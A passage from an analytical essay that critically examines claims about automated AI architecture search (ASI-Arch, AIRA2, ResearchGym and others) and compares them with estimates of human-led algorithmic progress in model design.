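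The total also depends on how many candidates the researchers chose to test at the larger scale. According to the revised figures, they tested about 150 of the 1,350 eligible designs, and 105 (70%) passed. Testing more of the rest would almost certainly have added discoveries, even if the agents had proposed no new designs.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported using about 20,000 GPU-hours in total, split equally between the small and the larger models, or about 190 GPU-hours per discovery. One could reasonably forecast that another 20,000 GPU-hours would bring about a hundred more discoveries, but only with the same system, starting design and threshold for a discovery. Nobody has shown that the same rate holds elsewhere. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction, accepting that the engineering is real and useful but denying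 that the result is a universal law of discovery. The forum marked the post as being of insufficient quality, so it shouldn't count for much as a source, but the arithmetic supports it on this point.

### What happened to the best designs

The average fitness of the 50 best designs is a better measure of progress than the count. It rose quickly, then flattened after about 900 designs. Xu and colleagues attribute the flattening to the sigmoid and report that the underlying loss and accuracy of the top 50 kept improving.

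Their explanation makes sense, because the sigmoid turns an input of 0 into 0.50, 1 into 0.73, 2 into 0.88 and 3 into 0.95, so equal improvements add less and less to the score. The 10% limit also matters. DeltaNet's average accuracy at 20 million parameters was 36.2%, which puts the limit at about 39.9%, and one of the listed designs reached 40.7%. The judge's scale also has a ceiling, because a design that matches Gated DeltaNet already gets a 10. Xu and colleagues designed the score to saturate so that the agents could not do well by pushing a single measure to an extreme.

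The average of the top 50 designs would improve even if the search learned nothing, so the continued improvement in loss and accuracy doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the search learned to produce better designs. If designs were random draws from a bell curve, the best 50 of 200 would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, the best 50 of 900 about 2.0, and the best 50 of 1,773 about 2.3. The average would rise quickly at first and more slowly after about 900 designs, much as it did in ASI-Arch.

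The real search may have done better than this. One could check by rerunning it with the same language model and prompts, but without the results of earlier experiments, and comparing the two runs. The July 2025 version had no detailed ablation of this kind, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the cost of each design.

### The finalists at 340 million parameters

The five finalists of 2025 all send information along several paths and use learned gates to set how much each path contributes. PathGateFusionNet, for example, first divides its output between a direct copy of the input and a pool of context, then divides the context among short-range, long-range and DeltaNet-style paths. In FusionGatedFIRNet, the gates open independently, so a strong local signal doesn't have to suppress a global one. HierGateNet sets a learned minimum for every path to keep any of them from shutting off completely.

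Xu and colleagues trained these five designs and three human-made ones on 15 billion tokens each. The last column of the table shows the average recalculated without BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, eight tests | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 27.41 | 46.54% | 45.72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.62 | 47.32% | 45.50% |
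| Mamba2 | 27.08 | 47.84% | 46.21% |
| The five ASI-Arch designs | 26.37 to 26.80 | 48.18% to 48.51% | 46.42% to 46.79% |

This is the best evidence in the July 2025 version. All five designs beat all three human ones in every column of the table and had lower perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The models were trained from scratch on much more text, so a lucky score in an earlier stage can't by itself explain the result.

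DeltaNet's low BoolQ score exaggerates the finalists' lead over it. DeltaNet scored 52.2% on that test, while every other model scored at least 58%. Without BoolQ, the lead falls from 1.6–2.0 points to 0.7–1.1. Their lead over Mamba2 is smaller still, at 0.2 to 0.6 points. These are useful improvements of the kind that human researchers publish regularly, but they don't resemble the jump from recurrent networks to the Transformer.

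### The finalists at 1.3 billion parameters

For the revision, Xu and colleagues trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. On average, the best one scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 points higher. The abstract's statement that the best architecture's improvement was nearly three times that of Mamba2 comes from these scores. The comparison sounds more impressive than it is because Mamba2's improvement was so small. At 340 million parameters, the gains were 1.97 and 1.30 points, a ratio of only 1.5.

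The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks the team used during development, but only 0.29 on new ones. Some shrinkage is normal when a search selects its winners on particular tests. The 0.29 figure is probably closer to what another user would get. One finalist was only 0.07 points ahead of DeltaNet overall.

Gated DeltaNet, the baseline for what counted as a discovery, averaged 0.58 points below DeltaNet across the fourteen tests in this comparison. It scored 6.6 points lower on the yes/no questions, which accounts for 0.47 points of that gap. On the other thirteen tests, it averaged only about 0.12 points lower.

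At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet had scored 7.9 points higher than DeltaNet on the same test. Without that test, it would have finished slightly below DeltaNet at that size too, instead of 0.8 points above. Scores on this test probably vary for reasons that have little to do with architecture, since it seems unlikely that the gate helps a small model answer yes/no questions and hurts a larger one by about as much.

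A 6.6-point swing on one test is enough to produce more than Mamba2's entire gain over DeltaNet, or about half of the best ASI-Arch design's gain. Repeating each run with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data, would show how much of the 0.97 points is luck. Xu and colleagues report no such repeats at 1.3 billion parameters. The best design is probably better than DeltaNet, since its lead is the largest and the 2025 finalists were consistently ahead on perplexity. But the size of its advantage is uncertain, and the ranking among the five finalists means very little.

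### Speed and memory

The ASI-Arch designs are also slower to train than DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, they used more memory and processed between 3,426 and 4,168 tokens a second, compared with 5,063 for DeltaNet. In the time DeltaNet takes to train on 100 billion tokens, these designs would train on 68 to 82 billion.

To break even on training time, a design would have to reach DeltaNet's performance with 18% to 32% fewer tokens. It is hard to tell from benchmark averages whether any of them does, because converting a gain of 0.97 points into tokens requires a curve showing how DeltaNet's own score rises with further training. The Evolved Transformer had the same problem, and lost its advantage once So and colleagues counted the time each step took.

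Part of the slowdown may be temporary. Human researchers have written specialised GPU code for DeltaNet, but Xu and colleagues said in 2025 that they had not written any for the new designs. Better code would narrow the gap, though a network with several parallel paths and gates will probably still do more work per token than one without them. The revision clearly improves on the July 2025 version, which gave no speed comparison.

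### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues also tried to trace where the agents' ideas came from. They used a language model to list the components each design changed, based on the design's stated motivation, which gave about 5,000 entries. A language model then classified each entry as coming from the literature, the system's own experiments or neither.

| Origin | All designs | State-of-the-art designs | Other designs |
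|---|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the successful designs drew more on experiments. They say this proves that an AI has to explore and analyse, not just reuse past successes, to produce breakthroughs. The evidence is much weaker than that, because the difference is seven percentage points and the successful designs probably account for only about 300 of the 5,000 entries. A sample of 300 can easily be off by three points in either direction, and by more if components of the same design tend to share an origin. The labels are also a language model's guesses about where another model's ideas came from.

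Timing could also explain the pattern. Late in the search, the agents had more experimental results to draw on and better parent designs to modify, so later designs could be both better and more reliant on experiments without one causing the other.

The low share of original components, only about a tenth, is more informative. Components that counted as original were also less common in the successful designs than in the rest. The successful designs concentrated on a smaller set of familiar components, while the others contained more of the rarely used ones. Xu and colleagues compare this with the way human scientists build on proven methods. It also means that ASI-Arch depended heavily on the hundred or so papers people had given it. Steadily recombining ideas from those papers doesn't show how fast the system could continue once it had used them up.

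### Fewer experiments on larger models

Liu and colleagues worked on the same problem but tested far fewer candidates. Their agents evaluated 63 in 80 rounds, compared with 1,773 for ASI-Arch, and tested each one at 150 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, each evaluation used over 100 times as much as one of ASI-Arch's small runs.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to GDN2, a newer relative of Gated DeltaNet. The usual memory is a matrix whose output depends on the query, while the second is a single vector that gives every query the same information. When a token arrives, the two memories jointly predict its value. The network corrects the vector first, then fits the matrix to the remaining error. Information useful to every query therefore goes into the vector, and the matrix can specialise. This changes the learning rule itself, whereas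 the ASI-Arch finalists mostly put new gates around existing parts.

Liu and colleagues report that the design beat Gated DeltaNet and two newer human designs, KDA and GDN2, at 150 million parameters, and that it remained effective at about 1.3 billion. These are stronger baselines than the ones used for ASI-Arch. The two searches used different language models, data and tests, so comparing them can't show which approach is better. But the comparison does show that counting discoveries would be a poor measure of progress here, because Liu and colleagues selected one design from 63, and it may well be a larger advance than most of ASI-Arch's 105.

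## How the best result improves as a search runs longer

Since even a search that learns nothing has a rising improvement curve, judging a real one requires knowing what luck alone would produce.

### The best of N random draws

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the quality of each candidate is an independent draw from one fixed bell curve. The best of N draws then lies near the level that only one draw in N exceeds. Far above the average, the share of draws beyond x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives

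x ≈ √(2 ln N)

The formula is somewhat too high for realistic values of N, but it has the right shape.

| Draws | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly half of what the first 100 draws provided.

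In a single search, the best score rises in steps instead of following this curve smoothly, and the flat stretches between steps tend to get longer. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. After n draws, there is an even chance that the best score will stay the same for the next n. A long flat stretch is therefore normal and doesn't by itself show that the search can no longer improve.

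A search that learns can beat this curve because the distribution it draws from can improve. For example, an agent that modifies its best design so far starts later attempts from better designs. If learning raised the average candidate by a thousandth of a standard deviation per experiment, the average would rise by 10 standard deviations over 10,000 experiments, compared with the 3.9 expected from luck alone.

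A search's best result can also fall below the curve. Unlike the bell curve, the performance of real designs has an upper limit, and progress slows as a search approaches it. If an agent's 100 experiments are small variations on ten ideas, its best result will be closer to the best of ten draws than to the best of 100. And an agent that only modifies its current best design can get stuck on a design that no single change improves, even though better designs exist.

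### Agents with and without shared results

One experiment comes close to comparing independent draws with learning. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent system from Meta and reports its results on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The score is the percentile rank the system would have had among the human entrants, from 0 for last place to 100 for first. Agents may use any method, including pretrained models and combinations of several models, so the results cover general machine-learning tasks and provide little evidence about architecture.

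In the full system, eight agents each have their own GPU and share a pool of solutions. An agent takes one or two solutions from the pool, improves or combines them, and adds the result. For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight agents without the pool. These agents began every solution from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts, and the system kept the best solution.

Without a shared pool, the score of eight agents barely improved, from 64.0 after 24 hours to 65.2 after 72. With the pool, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. A single agent building on its own earlier solutions reached 63.5 after 72 hours with an eighth of the GPUs. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the single agent and the eight isolated agents are nearly tied, but the gap of nearly 11 points between sharing and not sharing is much harder to attribute to chance.

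Sharing also produced a better score for the same amount of GPU time. Eight agents with the pool scored 59.9 after three hours, while one agent scored 56.8 after 24 hours.

### AIRA2's formula for agents and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these improvement curves:

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank, t the number of hours and N the number of agents. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of hours or agents adds about the same amount to g once the numbers are large. The outer expression converts g to a value between 0 and 100, so equal increases in g raise P by less and less. The researchers obtained α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854 from runs with one, two, four and eight agents on the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro. The fit accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.98).

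The paper does not state the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces its results. For eight agents and 72 hours, log(γt + 1) = log(190.4) = 2.28 and log(βN + 1) = log(39.8) = 1.60. This gives g = 0.973 × 2.28 × 1.60 = 3.55 and a predicted score P of 78.0, compared with an observed score of 76.0. Natural logarithms would give a P of about 95. For sixteen agents, which nobody tested, the formula predicts 80.8.

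The table compares the observed scores with those from the formula, which are in brackets.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 (41.5) | 56.8 (57.4) | 63.5 (63.0) |
| 4 | 56.9 (54.7) | 71.2 (69.7) | 76.5 (74.4) |
| 8 | 59.9 (59.6) | 71.8 (73.8) | 76.0 (78.0) |

The fit is good overall but weakest where extrapolation would begin. According to the fit, going from four agents to eight should add 3.6 points at 72 hours, but in the experiment it added nothing. Random variation could hide a gain of that size. Still, the observed advantage of eight agents over four shrank from 3.0 points at three hours to 0.6 at 24 and had disappeared by 72, so I would not put much weight on the extrapolated 80.8 for sixteen agents.

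The ceiling of 100 is also an assumption, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula that approaches a perfect score with unlimited time or agents. The results on individual competitions make that look optimistic. On six of the 30, the system still scored below 40 after 72 hours, whichever of the two language models it used. In a competition on toxic comments, for example, it scored about 8 throughout. If those six stayed below 40, the average could not exceed 88 even with first place in all the others.

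Even if the ceiling is right, the formula implies very slow progress towards it. Eight agents would need about 26 years to reach a score of 90. With the best possible split between agents and hours, reaching 90 would take about 95,000 GPU-hours, 164 times the 576 GPU-hours that produced the score of 76.

To test whether the formula holds for another language model, Hambardzumyan and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the same value of β, assuming that the benefit of extra agents depends on how the agents share work rather than on the language model. They refitted α and γ using only runs with one and two agents, then predicted the scores for eight. The typical error was 3.6 points, which is good for a forecast at four times the largest number of agents used in the refit.

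The errors follow a pattern, however. With the new parameters (α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481), the formula gives 62.4 at three hours, when the real score was 71.7, and 86.9 at 72 hours, when it was 83.1. The new model improved faster at first and then levelled off more than the formula predicted. α nearly tripled and γ fell by more than four-fifths, so the assumed effect of adding agents carried over but not the shape of the curve over time.

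Changing the language model also mattered more than running the search longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 with eight agents in 24 hours, slightly above the formula's estimate for Gemini 3.0 Pro with sixteen agents in 72 hours, a run that would use six times as many GPU-hours.

### A power law from one long search

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* fits a different curve to a search over designs for video classifiers. Its author, Xiaoyi Li, analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which two language-model agents ran over 27 days. The agents picked a pretrained network to process the frames, a smaller network to combine them over time, and the training settings. Nearly all the parts came from lists that people had written, so the search is closer to older NAS than to ASI-Arch. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well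 a model ranks collision videos above the rest.

Li modelled the best score after N experiments as

a − b·N^(−c)

where a is the ceiling, b sets the size of the initial gap below it, and c determines how quickly the gap closes. The fit covers the 3,003 experiments that finished after the last of four major bug fixes. It gives c = 0.11 with an R² of 0.93. Halving the remaining gap requires multiplying N by 2^(1/c), which for c = 0.11 is about 545. A search that had run 1,000 experiments would need 545,000 to get halfway from its current best score to the ceiling.

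The high R² is weak evidence that the search follows a power law, as Li acknowledges. A best-so-far curve never goes down, and most such curves look somewhat like a power law. When Li shuffled the order of the experiments at random and refitted the formula, the average R² was still 0.81, and about one shuffle in twenty fit as well as the real sequence.

The exponent also depends on which experiments are included. A fit to the whole campaign gives a c of 0.34, so halving the gap takes only about eight times as many experiments, but the R² drops to 0.47 because the bug fixes produced sudden jumps. For the later fit, Li restarted the count after the final bug fix, so roughly the 7,500th experiment became the first. By then the agents had seen thousands of results, many of them wrong because of the bugs. Restarting the count changes a power law's exponent even if the search itself stays the same.

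Comparing exponents between search methods is also risky, because a low exponent like the agents' could be a sign of learning. Shuffling the order of the experiments gave a much higher exponent, c = 0.99. Shuffling moves late results forward, so if the agents' designs improved over time, the shuffled curve would rise faster than the real one. It did, reaching 0.9944 after 500 experiments compared with 0.9901 in the real order. Random draws from any pool with a fixed top score also give an exponent near 1 when the scores near the top are evenly spread.

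Li's fairer comparison uses 172 new designs drawn at random and trained from scratch. The best of the first 100 scored 0.9751, while the best of the agents' first 100 experiments after the last fix scored 0.9852. The result favours the agents, but unlike the random search, they could learn from the earlier experiments.

A more basic problem is that the preprint's scores conflict. It reports 0.9245 as the campaign's best result, yet the fitted curve is at about 0.99, and even the random designs would have beaten 0.9245. Li describes both sets of numbers as average precision on validation data and does not explain the difference. Li also gives the ceiling as 0.994, but a standard tuning program choosing among the agents' finished experiments found one that scored 0.9949. Li says that the full dataset is public, so someone could resolve these discrepancies. Until then, c = 0.11 is better treated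 as an illustration of slow progress than as a measurement.

### Why searches level off

A curve can flatten because few better designs remain, or because the agent has stopped finding them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) makes it possible to tell these apart because each of its tasks had a known better solution. The study took the code of five research papers from 2025, removed the method each paper proposed, and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to improve on the older methods that remained. The tasks range from reinforcement learning to matching images with text. Each run had up to 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of language-model use.

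Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest method the agent had been given. Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the time on retries. On four of the five tasks, the method withheld from the agent was still better than anything it had found.

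The agent's results plateaued partly because it repeated itself. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, where a network has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, the agent gave its methods different names but combined the same two techniques each time. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method, it still fell short of the older methods in the runs they describe, often because the code failed or time ran out. They also link the plateau to the growing record of past steps the agent had to track. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well keep improving their results for longer than nine hours.

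*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) measured the slowdown using public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes improved the result, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, by an average of 0.3%. The expected gain per attempt therefore fell from about 2.5% to about 0.13%, a factor of nearly 20. Most of that decline came from smaller gains rather than a lower success rate.

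Some of the decline is probably unavoidable, since the easiest improvements are found first. But Ji and Ding found that language models also became worse at judging what to try next. They showed a model two proposed changes, usually one that had helped and one that had not, and asked which was better. They counted only the cases where it gave the same answer whichever change came first. Early in a search, the model was right 82.8% of the time. After three or more successful changes had accumulated, it was right only 56.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the outcomes of a few similar past attempts raised its late-search accuracy to 83.5%, while a full record of the search raised it only to 70.8%.

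The researchers then built this into a search. Before each experiment, the agent proposes five changes, a language model compares them in pairs using similar past results, and only the winner gets a training run. They tested the search on nanochat, a small language model used in Karpathy's autoresearch loop, with 100 experiments of 30 minutes each and five repeats.

| Method | Improvement in bits per byte after 100 experiments |
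|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run the predicted best | 8.4% |
| The same, with results of similar past attempts | 10.7% |

Proposing more ideas did not help without a way to choose between them. The full method also improved much faster early on, by 8.9% after 30 experiments compared with 3.3% for the plain loop. Much of this early lead came from finding one large change sooner, a smaller batch size. Batch size is a training setting, so the result shows faster improvement of a training script, not necessarily of an architecture. On two other tasks, the full method matched the plain loop's 100-experiment result after 54 experiments (image classification) and 63 experiments (forecasting).

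Working in teams may delay a plateau too. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents form teams around different ideas, criticise one another's proposals before running them, and keep a shared list of failures. On the nanochat task, the teams reached a given loss in 34 experiments, while a single agent based on Karpathy's loop and using the same language model needed 65.

In a second, more revealing comparison by Gao and colleagues, both systems started from a model that the teams had already improved. The teams found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. Someone watching only the single agent might have concluded that the model was close to its limit. The comparison counts only training experiments, so it leaves out the computation used for discussion between agents. The teams also differed from the single agent in several ways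 at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether they did better because of shared failures, criticism or the variety of ideas.

### Searching architectures or tuning settings

How much the best result improves during a search also depends on what the agent is allowed to change. In Wijaya's study, architectural changes produced most of the gain on English text, but for molecules, tuning alone did better than a search that could change anything.

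The random-draw model could explain both results. Architectural changes are riskier than small adjustments to settings, so their results are probably worse on average but more spread out. Suppose tuning gives draws with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while architectural changes have an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. After 10 draws, the expected best result is 1.5 for tuning and 1.1 for architecture. After 100, it is 2.5 for tuning and 3.0 for architecture. An architecture search can therefore start behind tuning and overtake it later, and Wijaya's roughly 100 experiments per run may have been too few for that to happen on molecules. The standard architecture may also already suit molecules well, leaving little room for improvement. Longer runs would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

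*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* uses a different kind of evidence to argue that architecture is important. Among 838 of the dashcam experiments, the choice of networks accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings for 6%. However, the agents had tried some combinations far more often than others, and when Li took ten experiments from each, the figure fell to 50%. Most of the effect came from choosing the right pretrained network for the frames. Once that choice was made, the choice of network for combining the frames over time explained only 3.5% of the variation. A search like this could gain a lot from one early decision and very little from later architectural choices. That alone would make the best score rise steeply and then stay nearly flat for a long time.

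### Forecasting from the early part of a curve

If improvement curves were regular, the first part of a search should show roughly where it will end. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, using progress curves of research agents from 13 public sources. They had forecasters, including recent language models and conventional curve-fitting programs, predict the rest of each curve from its early part. The agents worked on general research and engineering tasks rather than architecture searches.

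For a single run, no method tested predicted the best score better than assuming it would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues use a skill score that is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as repeating the last value, and negative for a worse one. The language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.11 and −0.05, and the curve-fitting program LC-PFN scored −0.08. None of these scores is clearly different from zero. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the task and the agent's settings made its errors 27% larger.

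The staircase shape explains much of this. The best score stays flat for long stretches, then improves at a time that is hard to predict. Repeating the last value is a good forecast for most of a run because most experiments leave the best score unchanged. The language models tended to predict gains during the flat stretches, when none came.

Several runs of the same task are more informative than one. From the first 20% of every run on a task, both frontier language models forecast the median final score with a skill of about 0.33. A simple baseline based on order statistics, the mathematics of the best of several random draws, did equally well.

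Zhao and colleagues found that the language models did help predict which tasks had the most improvement still to come. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.54 for the best conventional method. In a separate test, the ranking's correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. Someone with a limited budget could use such a ranking to choose which searches to continue, even without knowing when any particular search will next improve.

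This also explains how AIRA2's curve can be smooth when individual runs are not. Each point averages three runs on each of 30 competitions, and the jumps come at different times in different runs. A formula fitted to the average can be accurate but nearly useless for predicting one search on one problem.

### Diminishing returns without a common exponent

Returns diminish in all of these studies, and the best result in a single run improves in steps. Random draws produce both patterns, so neither requires a special law of discovery. The rate of improvement varies, but the fitted exponents can't be used to determine it because they depend on choices that have little to do with the search.

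The assumed ceiling is the most important of these choices. With eight agents on Gemini 3.0 Pro, AIRA2's score rose from 59.9 at three hours to 76.0 at 72 hours. If the ceiling is 100, the gap to it shrank from 40.1 to 24.0, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.16. Halving the remaining gap would then take a run about 73 times as long. If the ceiling is 88, the highest possible average if six competitions stay below 40, the exponent is 0.27 and halving the gap takes a run about 13 times as long. Both curves fit the two observed scores, so we can't use those scores to determine which ceiling is correct.

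The units differ as well. Percentile rank depends on how closely the human entrants' scores were bunched, so a small gain in accuracy may pass hundreds of entrants or none. Average precision and bits per byte have their own scales and limits. There is no reason to expect the same exponent for all three measures, even if one agent of constant ability had done all the work.

The evidence is even thinner for architecture discovery. AIRA2's formula describes Kaggle competitions, Li's describes a choice among existing networks, and ASI-Arch's best-known result is only a count of discoveries. The most useful forecasts so far are for the same system on the same set of tasks, averaged over many runs and extrapolated by a modest factor. Forecasting how much better an architecture would be after a hundred times more experiments goes well beyond what those forecasts cover.

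## How fast human-led research has improved model design

Judging whether automated search is fast requires comparing it with human-led research. The usual measure of human progress is the rate of algorithmic progress, or how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of this yearly reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The estimates measure different things, and improvements in architecture account for only part of each.

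### Fitting a trend to past models

The main early measurement was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source classifiers and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019, that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the bar. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves about every three weeks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early networks might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match today's best ones, so a high bar makes later improvements look enormous.

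For language models, Ho and colleagues avoided picking a bar by fitting one formula to the whole history. They collected over 400 models tested on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of them, they had the four facts they needed: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. Their formula adds time to a training scaling law:

L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

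N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the year. A newer model performs as if it had more parameters and training data than it does, by factors that grow at the rates n and d. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not determine it from their data, and found that this barely affected the result.

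The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The often quoted factor of 2.8 comes from rounding the halving time to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review that uses updated data, gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

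Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Nobody has observed a gain that large, so the total is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their dataset that differed by even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 spent enough compute to make the comparison possible. The extrapolation assumes that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones. Versions of the formula that let the scaling exponents change over time predicted held-out models about as well, so Ho and colleagues couldn't tell from the data whether that assumption was right.

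### When better laboratories choose different amounts of data

The formula also assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort the result because laboratories decide how much to train after seeing how good their methods are.

A fit to historical models gives a biased estimate of progress if the quality of laboratories' methods is correlated with how much data they use. If laboratories with weaker methods use more data to compensate, models trained on more data will look only slightly better. The fit will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much improvement to the passing of time. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit will understate progress.

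The historical fit seems to overstate the rate of progress in using data. Its exponent on data was about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments that kept the methods fixed. The rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high on a log scale. If the same correction applied to the whole rate of progress, 2.8 times a year would become about 1.12 times.

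Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the experiments and the historical data could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data, and as 93% when they tended to be used with less. The exact figures depend on the assumed differences between laboratories, but errors this large in either direction are a good reason to look at experiments instead of historical data.

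### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each block instead of after it | Architecture | 1.87 |
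| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Training recipe | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Architecture | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GELU | Architecture | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Training recipe | under 1.05 |

None of these reaches a factor of two. All the individual gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, multiply to 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9 when they compared the complete modern Transformer with the LSTM.

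The components of a model may suit one another. If so, putting one old part into a modern network can hurt performance more than the part did in its original network, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Testing parts individually would therefore exaggerate how much each improvement contributed.

How much the gains overlap is less certain. For four changes made since 2017, multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55. The measured combined gain is 1.33 when comparing curves fitted to models of many sizes, but 2.7 when comparing individual training runs. For the full step from the LSTM, individual runs give 5.9, even further below 21.7. Both methods give a total below the product of the separate gains, so multiplying together the improvements that an automated search finds separately will probably overstate their total too.

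Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies of a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which each token uses only some of the network's feed-forward blocks), about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. The total was 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

Much of the missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute in larger models. In the fits described earlier, the scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer without the changes made since 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Most of the increase therefore came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer rather than from later refinements.

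Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the Transformer's shows how the gain grows. If the Transformer uses compute C, the gain is

(A_L/A_T)^(1/a_L) · C^(a_T/a_L − 1)

where L marks the LSTM's coefficients and T the Transformer's. For the early-style Transformer, the power of C is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. This is close to Hernandez and Brown's finding that a Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated only a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but they had modelled the Transformer's advantage as a fixed 4.6% cut in loss, which makes the gain nearly the same at every scale.

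Developers also gained from dividing their compute differently, without changing the architecture, and the gain was greater for larger models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the saving, which gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 times at 10²³.

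The table shows their reconstruction at 1.3·10²² FLOP, the scale they assign to 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated from logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360 | 100% |

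The two changes whose benefits grow with scale thus account for 88% of the total. The reconstructed figure is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and data, tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference. The 3.7 figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then switched, but for many models, outsiders don't know what proportions the developers used.

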